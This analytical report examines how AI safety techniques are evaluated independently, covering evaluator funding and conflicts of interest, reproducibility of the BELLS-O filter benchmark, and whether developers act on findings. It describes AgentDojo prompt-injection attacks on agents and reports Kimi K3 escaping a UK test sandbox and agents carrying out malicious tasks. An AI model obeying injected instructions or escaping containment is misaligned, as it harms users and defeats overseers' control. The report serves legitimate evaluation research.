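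A funder that pays to develop a technique and later to compare it with others may want that technique to win. The grant for BELLS-O raises no obvious conflict of this kind, because AISI does not sell filters. But AISI helped to develop the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, so it would have a stake in a comparison of data filtering with unlearning.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. It recommends more research on them but no particular remedy. Including people with different outlooks when choosing tests would probably help, but it would also slow the process.

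### Refusing developers' money

METR has tightened its rule against taking developers' money. In an undated post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now accepts no donations from employees of frontier developers.

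The rule prevents developers from cutting METR's budget in response to a bad report. Its main drawback is that METR has to find the money elsewhere while competing with AI companies for the same researchers. The founder's post described fundraising as a limit on recruitment. That limit has presumably eased, because METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller group that compares filters might not survive under the same rule.

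An organization that refuses money from AI developers may still accept other gifts from them. METR uses its free model access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer could disrupt METR's work by withdrawing that access. METR could reduce this risk by keeping enough money in reserve to buy the access itself, though it cannot buy access to an unreleased model.

### Pooled funds and public grants

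A pooled fund takes developers' money but doesn't let them choose who receives it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would pay for more than 30 comparisons at $300,000 each, the price in the earlier invented example.

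*Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that regulators require companies to fund evaluations without letting them choose the evaluator. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain" a third party for an independent audit, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). But that wording appears to let each company choose its own auditor, who would then have a reason to please it.

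A pooled fund would remove much of a tester's reason to favor one contributor over another, but the tester would still have reasons to avoid embarrassing all of them. If a free filter from a university outperformed every contributing company's own, for example, all the companies would dislike the result, and they could stop contributing if their contributions were voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, start the fund. That would be a practical way to raise money quickly, but it would make independent management more important.

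Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period, so that neither becomes too dependent on the other. Rotation works best when there are many qualified testers, but *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a small number of specialized private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. If each had to leave a client after a few years, the client would soon have no experienced tester left, and every new one would need time to learn the client's systems.

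Public funding avoids dependence on the companies. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should pay for evaluation as they pay for measurement standards, and that the law should protect publicly funded evaluators from the interests of the companies they test. The paper is about tests of what models can do, but its argument applies at least as well to comparisons of safety techniques.

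But governments may want domestic companies to do well or prefer results that support their policies. Public money can also be hard to get. Curi reports that the White House favors letting the industry police itself, which makes large federal grants for independent comparisons unlikely for now.

### Recusal and disclosure

Recusal means keeping a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular decision. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company. This is easy in a large organization, but three people wrote BELLS-O, so recusing one would have removed a third of the team.

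Partial recusal loses less expertise than full recusal. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes how two American heart associations write medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the maker of a drug or of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations. In a benchmark of safety techniques, a filter's inventor could similarly explain how to set it up but have no say in the tests or the scoring.

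Disclosure takes little effort and excludes no one's expertise. Epoch AI's *Support us* discloses that the group, which benchmarks models, invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. Readers can decide for themselves whether this troubles them. But disclosure leaves the conflict in place, and readers who learn that a publisher sells one of the filters it ranks still don't know how much to adjust that filter's score.

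### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The closest thing to a shared standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist. Transluce's *Governance* dates it to December 4, 2025. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the conditions cover access to the model, recusal, and pay that depends on the result. METR used the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce plans to use it to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI.

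Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has several loopholes:

- It asks whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or its direct competitors. This misses people who left recently, finished a consulting job or have an offer pending. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about the previous 48 months.
- It rules out control of the evaluator by the company under test, but not by a competitor, although the evaluator would have to disclose a competitor's shares.
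- It cannot prevent a tester from being lenient in the hope of future access.

The employment gap has already come up in practice. Someone who worked on a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's own assessment for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. That is to METR's credit, but it also supports the criticism, because a less careful tester could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing else.

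An investment by a competitor of the company being assessed can create a conflict of interest. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire has a possible reason to assess OpenAI harshly. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the shares but would not bar it from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, so disclosure seems proportionate.

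In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a shorter list that is stricter in some ways. More than 100 people signed it. Under its conditions, AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings. Evaluators also need funding that will continue after an unflattering report and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. The rule on other business would probably prevent Apollo from assessing a company that was also a major customer for Watcher.

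The signatories include the heads of FAR.AI, EleutherAI, Artificial Analysis and Transluce, who all signed in a personal capacity. Testers therefore wrote and endorsed the rules by which others will judge them. Doctors and accountants have also written rules for their own professions, and testers know where the practical problems lie. But such rules are likely to be most lenient on the arrangements their writers depend on, which is a good reason to have outsiders such as Bak-Coleman review them.

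Both sets of conditions fit the evaluation of one company's systems better than a comparison of techniques. For a comparison, a tester would have to answer the checklist separately for every entrant and disclose any stake in the kind of technique under test. Some of the most relevant questions would be new:

- Did the tester invent, fund or sell any of the techniques, or a competitor to them?
- Who chose the tests, and did they already know how any of the techniques performed on them?
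- Did any entrant see the results early enough to withdraw?

### Why builders may write the best tests

Strict independence could exclude the people best able to find flaws in a technique. Someone who has spent two years building filters knows which disguised harmful requests they miss and which harmless ones they wrongly flag. An outsider with no stake may write an easy test without realizing it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the University of Oxford, weighs conflicts of interest against the skill and information that good evaluations require. It includes AI companies among the possible developers, along with governments, government contractors and grant-funded third parties.

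Builders who test their own techniques have a mixed record. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1 and reported that plain prompting beat it, and Chanin exposed flaws in a benchmark he had helped to build. HarmBench, however, introduced R2D2 and led with its results against the attack used to train it. These cases differ partly in the builders' honesty, which a reader cannot judge in advance, and partly in whether the builders included a simple method that could beat their own.

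Builders can contribute their knowledge without controlling the result, as they did in TrojAI, where NIST held the test models. A benchmark of defenses could also ask each team to write attacks on the other teams' defenses, since the competitive motive that makes a team go easy on its own defense would make it search hard for flaws in the others.

Such a contest would need a neutral organizer with enough money to run it. The organizer would have to give each team the same time and budget, since a large company could otherwise overwhelm a university group with attacks. It would also need to check that the attacks reflect real threats, because a team could win by finding an obscure weakness in a competitor's filter that no criminal would use.

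## Reproducibility: what testers publish and what they withhold

Other researchers can check a comparison of techniques in three ways. They can rerun it with the same code and test items, which exposes software errors and should give nearly the same scores. They can repeat the study with new test items or models to see whether the ranking depended on the original ones. Or they can try to reach the same conclusion by a different method. For filters, that might mean putting each one in front of a chatbot and counting the harmful answers that reach the user.

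A successful rerun proves fairly little. If a test set wrongly labels harmless requests as harmful, everyone who reruns the test will get the same wrong ranking. And if a repeat with new data gives a different ranking, the original study may still have been right, since the filters may have improved in the meantime.

### What a rerun needs

The published BELLS-O results show that small details of a test can change its scores. Waibl and colleagues compared their November 2026 scores with those from a single run about six months earlier. The detection rate had changed by no more than 2 percentage points for 17 of 22 systems on plain requests, and for 16 on model answers. Most of the larger changes came from the researchers' own software and settings. The table gives an example of each thing others would need to rerun the test, with two examples taken from other parts of the study.

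| Needed for a rerun | Effect of changing it in BELLS-O |
| --- | --- |
| Code | New code for reading ThinkGuard's replies raised its detection rate on plain requests by 9.0 points |
| Prompts | A longer instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 95.5 to 91.8 percent |
| Test items | Rewriting 380 harmful requests lowered Ministral 3B's detection rate from about 97 to 94 percent |
| Model versions | Lakera Guard's detection rate on model answers rose by 7.8 points, most likely because its developer updated it |
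| Settings | Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero lowered ShieldGemma 2B's detection rate on plain requests by 6.5 points |
| Grading method | Leaving out written refusals, instead of counting them as misses, raised gpt-oss-20b's detection rate on model answers by 7.0 points |

All of these effects are larger than the 2-point gap between first and fifth place on plain requests. A tester who publishes only the test items and the final scores therefore hasn't given others enough to reproduce the ranking.

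To reproduce a comparison of training methods, others need either the trained models, such as those EleutherAI released, or the training data, settings and enough computing power to retrain the models.

Rerunning a comparison of filters is cheap by contrast. At BELLS-O's prices, sending all 21,277 jailbreak and prompt-injection items to GPT-5.2 costs about $22. Access can be a bigger obstacle than money. Some commercial filters are available only through free plans that allow too few requests for one full run, and Waibl and colleagues could not get access to two others.

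### How the BELLS findings changed

The three latest sets of BELLS results support different conclusions about whether companies should use specialized filters. In a July 2025 paper, Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models largely outperform specialized filters. In a mid-2026 abstract, Waibl and colleagues reported that on content moderation the best specialized filters matched leading general-purpose models at detection, ran five to ten times as fast and cost about a tenth as much. In November 2026, they kept the finding on detection, lowered the speed estimate to about five times as fast and withdrew the general claim about cost.

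Most of the change between 2025 and 2026 comes from which filters the researchers tested and what they tested them on. In 2025 they compared six general-purpose models with five specialized systems. Some of those systems were designed to recognize jailbreaks, but the researchers also tested them on plain harmful requests. One, LLM Guard, caught no plain requests in nine of 11 categories of harm. For BELLS-O, the researchers ran nearly every specialized system only on the task it was made for. They also added filters missing from the 2025 test, such as IBM's Granite Guardian and the eventual leader, Qwen3Guard.

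The 2025 ranking also relied on a single score, which Waibl and colleagues later abandoned. The published rates fit this formula:

BELLS score = ½ × (1 − false-positive rate) + ½ × (average detection rate on plain and disguised requests)

GPT-4 had a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent and detection rates of 86.8 and 86.6 percent, for a score of 0.926. A filter that never flagged anything would score 0.5, and LLM Guard scored 0.70 despite missing nearly every plain request. The lowest-ranked general-purpose model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825, slightly above the best specialized system, NVIDIA's NeMo, which scored 0.820 with a margin of error of 0.075. NeMo itself used a general-purpose model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

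The 2025 finding on jailbreaks has held up better. In 2026, general-purpose models again did better overall at recognizing disguised requests, on new test items and with mostly newer models. The repeat was not independent, because Mariaccia worked on both studies. In November the researchers also treated prompt injection separately, and specialized detectors did best there.

The claim about cost changed because it depended on which general-purpose model the filter was compared with and how the filter was run. The mid-2026 comparison used "frontier" models, which tend to be expensive. The November version also highlights cheap general-purpose models that perform well, and adds the cost of running filters on many requests at once (batching). The table shows how much three general-purpose models cost on plain requests relative to Qwen3Guard 8B.

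| General-purpose model | Cost relative to Qwen3Guard handling one request at a time | Cost relative to Qwen3Guard handling large batches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.8 times | 115 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.5 times | 15 times |
| Ministral 3B | 0.2 times | 7 times |

Depending on these choices, the specialized filter costs from about five times as much as the general-purpose model to less than a hundredth as much. A company with only a few requests an hour might also pay for a graphics processor that is mostly idle. The batched column is arguably the fairer comparison for a busy service, because the prices of general-purpose models already reflect batching across many customers. Waibl and colleagues used a cheaper, slower processor for the batched runs, so the difference between the columns reflects both the processor and the batching.

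The researchers also toned down other claims. In mid-2026 they called BELLS-O the first independent operational benchmark of its kind and said it covered every major specialized filter. In November they called it "an independent operational benchmark" that covers "the major specialized guardrails". They first said that one of their steps suppresses fingerprints in machine-written test items, and later said that the step is "meant to suppress them".

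These revisions count in the benchmark's favor. Waibl and colleagues listed the scores that had moved, traced several of the largest changes to their own software and admitted they could not explain others. A company that publishes a ranking to sell a filter has little reason to do this. The revisions also make the remaining findings more credible, because they show that the researchers will drop a claim when better measurements don't support it. However, people who read only the mid-2026 abstract may keep repeating the tenfold figure.

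### The conflict between openness and safety

Publishing test items lets others find mistakes in them, but harmful test items can help criminals. Developers can also train a filter on published items, either deliberately or by accident when collecting training data from the web. The filter may then score well without being any better at recognizing new attacks. Keeping the items secret prevents both problems, but then outsiders have to trust the tester's labels.

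Labels matter especially in comparisons of filters because the ranking can depend on how a dispute about them is resolved, as with Lakera Guard's alarms on disguised but harmless requests. Anyone who wants to judge such a dispute needs to read some of the requests.

#### Gated datasets

CeSIA gates the four datasets it built for BELLS-O, so only people it approves for a stated research purpose can use them. The most sensitive dataset contains 1,000 harmful answers. The code and leaderboard are public, so anyone can see how the scoring works, and approved researchers can also rerun the tests.

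Gating probably does little to stop a determined criminal from getting similar material, because Waibl and colleagues printed the instructions they used to write the harmful answers, and anyone can download the uncensored model that wrote those answers. But publishing the instructions also helps others write new test items with the same method. They would have to train their own model to rewrite the requests, since CeSIA did not release the one it used, but preparing the data and training the original took only about ten hours on one graphics processor.

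Gating also does not reliably prevent training on the test. An approved researcher could pass the files on, and CeSIA would have trouble finding out. The license forbids commercial use, which may discourage filter companies from misusing the files but could also make it harder for a company to check results it considers unfair.

#### Held-out test sets

A held-out test set gives stronger protection against tuning because nobody outside the testing organization sees the items. NIST held out the test models in TrojAI, and CeSIA held out an earlier BELLS dataset. The main drawback is that outsiders can't check the labels or look for near-duplicate items.

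Testers can combine the two approaches by publishing some items and holding back the rest. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, recommends using the held-out part as a control. Suppose that a filter catches 95 percent of 1,000 published harmful requests but only 88 percent of 300 held-out ones. The margin of error on the difference is

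1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 300) ≈ 3.9 points

The 7-point gap is therefore unlikely to be luck. If the tester divided the items at random, training on the published ones is a likely explanation. If not, the held-out items might be harder.

ISED warns that testers may need to withhold a large share of the test items, because developers can use published items to generate similar training data. It doesn't specify the exact share. Testers could limit the loss of transparency by regularly replacing the withheld items and publishing the old ones, so that outsiders could at least check past rankings.

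#### Selective disclosure

With selective disclosure, a tester gives some readers more detail than others. ISED distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the tested system. The public might learn how many jailbreaks succeeded and roughly how the test worked, while the developer receives the jailbreaks themselves so that it can fix the problem.

Telling a company exactly which requests its filter missed works well when the tester is evaluating one product. In a comparison, however, the company can train on those requests and rise in the next ranking. To keep the comparison fair, the tester would have to give every company the same kind of feedback or replace the requests before testing again.

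Testers could also withhold each item's text but publish its label, its category and every filter's verdict on it. Readers could then run paired tests like those in BELLS-O without seeing any harmful requests. They could also recalculate the ranking for the categories they care about, but they couldn't check the labels.

### A simulation of private test sets

Private tests can also mislead users if they reward different abilities from the public ones. Dave and colleagues explored this possibility in October 2026 with a simulated market for AI models. It contained six developers, 51 groups of users, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the media. Over 40 simulated months, the developers invested in six abilities, including reasoning, knowledge and safety, partly in response to scores on 13 benchmarks. Strategic decisions for developers, funders and the regulator were made by language models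 in one version and by fixed rules in another.

The researchers measured the gap between each developer's score on a benchmark and how well its model served the users whose needs best matched that benchmark. They compared a world with only public tests to one with only private tests. When language models made the decisions, private tests narrowed the gap on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The gap on those three widened in all ten runs. When decisions followed fixed rules instead, private tests narrowed the gap on nine benchmarks.

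The gap widened when a private test gave more weight to abilities in which developers were already strong. Each score in the simulation is a weighted sum of a model's abilities, so switching to a private test changes it by

change in score = sum over abilities of [ability × (private weight − public weight)]

In an invented example, a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. Its overall score is 0.57 on a public medical test that weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.35, and 0.60 on a private version that weights them equally. If the relevant users' satisfaction is 0.55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.02 on the public test to 0.05 on the private one, though the model serves them no better.

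Secrecy alone did not have this effect. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of runs, with no stable pattern. The choice of benchmarks also mattered. When the simulation started with a test of expert knowledge, the gaps for clinical and legal reasoning never widened in the runs with fixed rules.

A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is possible and under what conditions it would occur, but not how often real private tests widen the gap, because the researchers chose the weights, the users' needs and the definition of satisfaction. They present the results as hypotheses that need testing on real leaderboards.

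The results also provide little evidence about whether private tests stop developers from tuning to known items, which is the main argument for them. In the runs with fixed rules, 93 to 96 percent of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and very little came from developers changing what they worked on.

Dave and colleagues simulated tests of models, but the same problem could easily arise with filters. In BELLS-O, OpenAI's moderation service detected 95 percent of items involving harm to minors and 38 percent of those involving manipulation. At those rates, it would score about 67 percent on a test divided equally between the two categories, but about 84 percent if four in five items concerned harm to minors. A tester who keeps the items secret should therefore still publish how many there are in each category.

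### Reporting norms

Several groups have proposed standards for what testers should report. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends six kinds of information: who the auditors are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. The information on access includes whether the model had its safeguards on, which a reader needs to know before crediting a result to any technique. *Audit Cards* also recommends that auditors say what would make a result obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

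One paper scored 20 reports on leading AI systems, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. The scores measure disclosure, not quality, so a report could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed it.

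*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that collects published results and flags missing information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results. At least one basic detail needed for a rerun, such as the temperature or maximum answer length, was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers usually have nothing to compare it with. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the system's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.

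These figures cover AI evaluation in general, so comparisons of safety techniques may be better or worse documented. The records are also organized by model and benchmark. A filter could perhaps be listed as a model, but two training methods applied to the same model would presumably be listed as two different models, with no indication that they belong to the same experiment.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* for third-party evaluators. But the document mostly covers automated tests of what models can do, and it explicitly excludes tests of safeguards, even automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

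Some of its advice still applies to comparing techniques. It recommends always scoring outputs the same way, but allows evaluators to vary the prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. By that reasoning, a tester looking for the best possible filter could have given Claude Sonnet 4.6 the longer instruction that suited it better. The network also asks evaluators to record every change made while refining a test. In a comparison, that record would show whether the tester had put more effort into one technique than another.

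Canada's guidance is one in a series of posts by members of the same network. ISED asks evaluators to report at least the test's purpose and method, the exact system and settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

None of the four sets a standard for comparing safety techniques, though a tester who followed them all would report most of what a rerun needs. A standard for comparisons would also have to cover:

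- how much time the tester spent tuning each technique, and on what data
- the settings of each technique, including the threshold at which a filter flags something
- any technique that the tester tried and left out, with the reason
- how the techniques did on the same items, so that readers can test the differences between them

Checklists can become a burden, and Reuel and colleagues note that testers have seldom adopted this kind of documentation. Their system avoids some of the work by extracting details from what testers have already published. That would not help document tuning effort, which testers have to record as they go.

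### Models that change or disappear

Once a developer withdraws a closed model, testers can no longer repeat their tests on it, however well they documented them. xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast between the two BELLS-O runs, so Waibl and colleagues could not include it in their repeated tests. Its published scores may be correct, but nobody can check them through xAI's service any more. Anthropic has since deprecated Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning it plans to withdraw that model too.

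A model's results can also change while its name stays the same. GPT-5.2's detection rate on plain requests fell by 4.3 points between the two runs, even though the researchers specified an exact, dated version. They could not identify the cause, but noted that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack", the software and hardware that the provider uses to run the model. GPT-5.2 would have ranked second among the 22 systems in the earlier run but tied for twelfth in November.

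Open weights make such changes much easier to investigate. Results for three filters that Waibl and colleagues ran on rented processors also changed by more than 2 points, but the researchers traced each change to their own software or settings. Anyone who has kept a copy of those filters can run the same version years later. This advantage largely disappears when another company runs the open model. For example, gpt-oss-20b failed to give a verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 plain requests in each of five supposedly identical runs through an outside provider.

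Testers can save every reply they receive, which at least lets others check the scoring later. They can also run the same few open filters in exactly the same way in every round. If the open filters' scores stay the same while a closed filter's score falls, the closed filter has probably changed. If all the scores move together, the tester should first look for a mistake in the test.

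## Whether developers adopt what the comparisons favor

Even a fair, independent and repeatable comparison of safety techniques may not change what developers do. Public evidence that a developer changed its practice because of an outside result is hard to find. Developers rarely explain why they chose one technique over another, and when they do change something, an outside comparison is usually only one of several possible reasons.

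### Degrees of influence

An outside result can influence developers to different degrees. The table uses an invented ranking of filters as its example.

| Degree | Example | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result cited | A developer mentions the ranking in a system card or an advertisement | Someone at the company has read it |
| Test reused | The developer runs the same test on its next model | The company finds the test useful, whatever it does about the score |
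| Technique changed or dropped | The developer replaces its filter with one that ranked higher | Uptake, if the ranking was the reason |
| Technique required | A regulator or large customer insists on a filter that does as well as the leaders | Uptake that no longer depends on the developer's goodwill |

Citing a result or reusing a test doesn't protect anyone by itself. The degrees of adoption also don't have to occur in this order, since a regulator could require a filter that no developer had ever cited.

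The case that a comparison caused a change is convincing if the change came long enough after the result to be a response to it, the developer cited the result as a reason, and no other explanation fits better. The developer's stated reason is useful but not decisive, because a company may credit an outside tester for a fix it had already planned. It may also not mention a result that did prompt a change, since crediting the tester means admitting a fault.

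Comparing companies can help to rule out other explanations. Suppose that a ranking exposes one company's weak protection, and that over the next six months the share of successful attacks on its models falls from 40 to 15 percent. On similar models that the tester left out, the share falls from 40 to 25 percent. Then

effect of the ranking ≈ (40 − 15) − (40 − 25) = 10 points

The other 15 points of improvement would probably have happened anyway. The 10 points are themselves a rough estimate. Companies outside the ranking can also read it and respond, which would make the true effect larger than 10 points. With so few leading developers, one company's decision to hire a better safety team could also account for the whole difference.

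### How often developers answer in public

The broadest evidence on how companies respond to outside testers comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on November 18, 2026. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety policies.

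The researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly credited to the finding. The researchers found no such response to 154 of the findings (86 percent).

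Policymakers did not do much better. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19 percent, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent does not mean that companies ignored all those findings, because the count misses every silent fix. If companies quietly fixed a share *s* of the 154 problems, then

share of findings that led to a fix = (25 + 154 × s) / 179

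If *s* were one half, the share would be 57 percent instead of 14. Nobody outside the companies knows the real value of *s*. Errors in the other direction are also possible, since a company can document a new safeguard that does not work well.

The count would probably miss an example from FAR.AI. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI reports that its testing of GPT-5 and its disclosure of results from another benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, led OpenAI and Google to make fixes. Those fixes would not meet the Belfer Center's definition unless the companies documented them themselves and credited FAR.AI. FAR.AI knows what it told the companies, but it also had a reason to emphasize its influence, because the same post announced new funding.

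Companies may keep fixes quiet to avoid helping attackers, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a company has fixed a weakness or decided to leave it unfixed.

The study also concerns findings about models, which typically don't tell a developer which technique to use. If testers report that a model helps with cyberattacks, the developer might add a filter, retrain the model or restrict who can use it. Nobody appears to have measured whether developers adopt the winners of technique comparisons more or less often than they respond to such findings. They might do so more often because a comparison offers a ready solution, or less often because it rarely embarrasses a particular company.

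The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. For safety techniques, such a mechanism might require a developer to state within 90 days whether it will adopt a method that clearly outperformed its own, and to explain why if it won't.

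### AgentDojo, a test that spread

AgentDojo is probably the best example of a technique benchmark that others have reused. Researchers at ETH Zurich released it in 2024 to test defenses against prompt injection. In each test, an AI agent works on a user's task in a simulated setting, such as an office workspace or a travel booking app, while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The benchmark measures whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it obeys the attacker.

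A tester can keep the agent the same and change the defense. One defense scans incoming data for hidden instructions. Another makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside data, so an injected instruction to send an email fails if the agent has not selected the email tool.

Governments adopted the test early. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, made its own version for research into agent hijacking and defenses against it, according to NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. CAISI reports that its technical staff spent several days extending the framework and fixing bugs in the standard attack scenarios. UK AISI includes the test in its public collection, and its *AgentDojo* notes that the American version grew out of a joint exercise between the two institutes.

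Among developers, xAI has used AgentDojo most visibly. The company used it as the hijacking test in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), and again in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). The scores have not steadily improved. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported that attacks succeeded 5 percent of the time against the version that reasons before answering and 1 percent against the version that does not. Five months later, the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) listed an attack success rate of 33 percent.

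xAI may have changed the test's settings between the two cards, so the model itself may not have become so much weaker. But Grok 4.20 also did worse on AgentHarm, which measures how often an agent carries out malicious tasks. The rate rose from 14 and 4 percent for the two versions of Grok 4.1 to 30 percent for Grok 4.20, while failures to refuse harmful chat requests fell from 7 and 5 percent to zero. Publishing the AgentDojo score did not stop xAI from releasing the model.

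The ETH Zurich researchers built AgentDojo so that people could compare defenses, but xAI uses it to evaluate models. Its model cards give a single attack success rate for each version of a model, so a reader cannot learn from them which defense xAI used or whether another would have done better. The original comparison may have influenced developers' choice of defenses in ways they have not disclosed, but the public record shows only that they reused the test.

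Developers have since helped produce newer tests of this kind. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a paper that the center wrote with Gray Swan, the British institute and several leading AI companies, using attacks from a public contest. Companies that help run a test will probably take its results more seriously, though they also gain some influence over what it measures.

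### IBM's publicity and DeepMind's retreat

IBM cited its results on GuardBench, the European Commission's filter benchmark, but did not base its Granite Guardian filters on them. It had already released the filters when the leaderboard opened. IBM Research presented the ranking as confirmation of its internal findings, and one of its researchers said the team was not surprised.

The ranking may have influenced customers instead. IBM's top four filters scored 85 or 86 percent, while the best from NVIDIA or Meta scored 82. In an article published only about a week after the leaderboard opened, IBM reported nearly 36,000 downloads of its top three filters, but it did not say how many came before the opening. Measuring the ranking's effect would require weekly downloads before and after the opening, both for IBM's filters and for similar ones that ranked lower.

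Google DeepMind is a better example of a developer cutting back on a technique after a comparison, though it ran the comparison itself. In March 2025 its interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, the tools that split a model's internal activity into readable features. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages that were not in the detectors' training data. Simple linear probes, which check for a single pattern in the model's activity, did better and required little computation.

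The timing is also consistent with outside influence, since AxBench had reported two months earlier that sparse autoencoders trailed simpler methods at steering and detection. In its summary, DeepMind cited both its own result and parallel work as reasons for the decision. But the team presented its own test first, and that test is enough to explain the decision. Outside comparisons may have made the team more confident, but nothing public shows that it would have decided differently without them.

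It is also hard to say which comparisons in this field come from outside the developers. Neel Nanda, who led DeepMind's team, helped create SAEBench, a public benchmark of the same tools. A developer whose staff help write public comparisons may learn the results before anyone else.

The case does support comparing techniques in general. A test against a simple baseline persuaded a leading team to redirect work it had invested heavily in, probably because the test used a task the team cared about and models it knew. An outside tester who wants the same effect may need to ask developers which task would change their minds before designing the test.

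### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from both the training data and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

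Moonshot changed a technique and compared versions with and without it, which is the right kind of test, and the effect was modest. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model scored 33 percent, so the new model is far better at hacking than its predecessor even after the removal. A model can presumably learn much of what it needs for hacking from ordinary programming.

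Outside research could have suggested the idea, since *Deep Ignorance* had shown in 2025 that filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats. But in that study, EleutherAI filtered the data before training its models from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. If so, the removal could affect only the added training, and K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned.

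Moonshot's stated reason, as AsiaOne quotes it, was that it did not want to release open weights that would extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. AsiaOne's account mentions no outside comparison. There are several other possible causes:

- **An outside finding about the previous model.** The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped with exploits and cyberattacks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.
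- **An incident.** The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records that in August K3 got out of a sealed test environment through a configuration flaw and reached the internet. It caused no direct harm.
- **Law.** A week before the release, China proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on tools that find software flaws.

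The proposed law came too late to have prompted the change by itself, unless Moonshot had advance notice. The institutes' finding that K3 failed to refuse is a more plausible cause. Anyone can train refusals out of a model with open weights, so Moonshot would have had good reason to remove the ability instead of training the model to refuse. But Moonshot has not confirmed that the finding influenced it, and the finding came from a model evaluation rather than a comparison of safety techniques.

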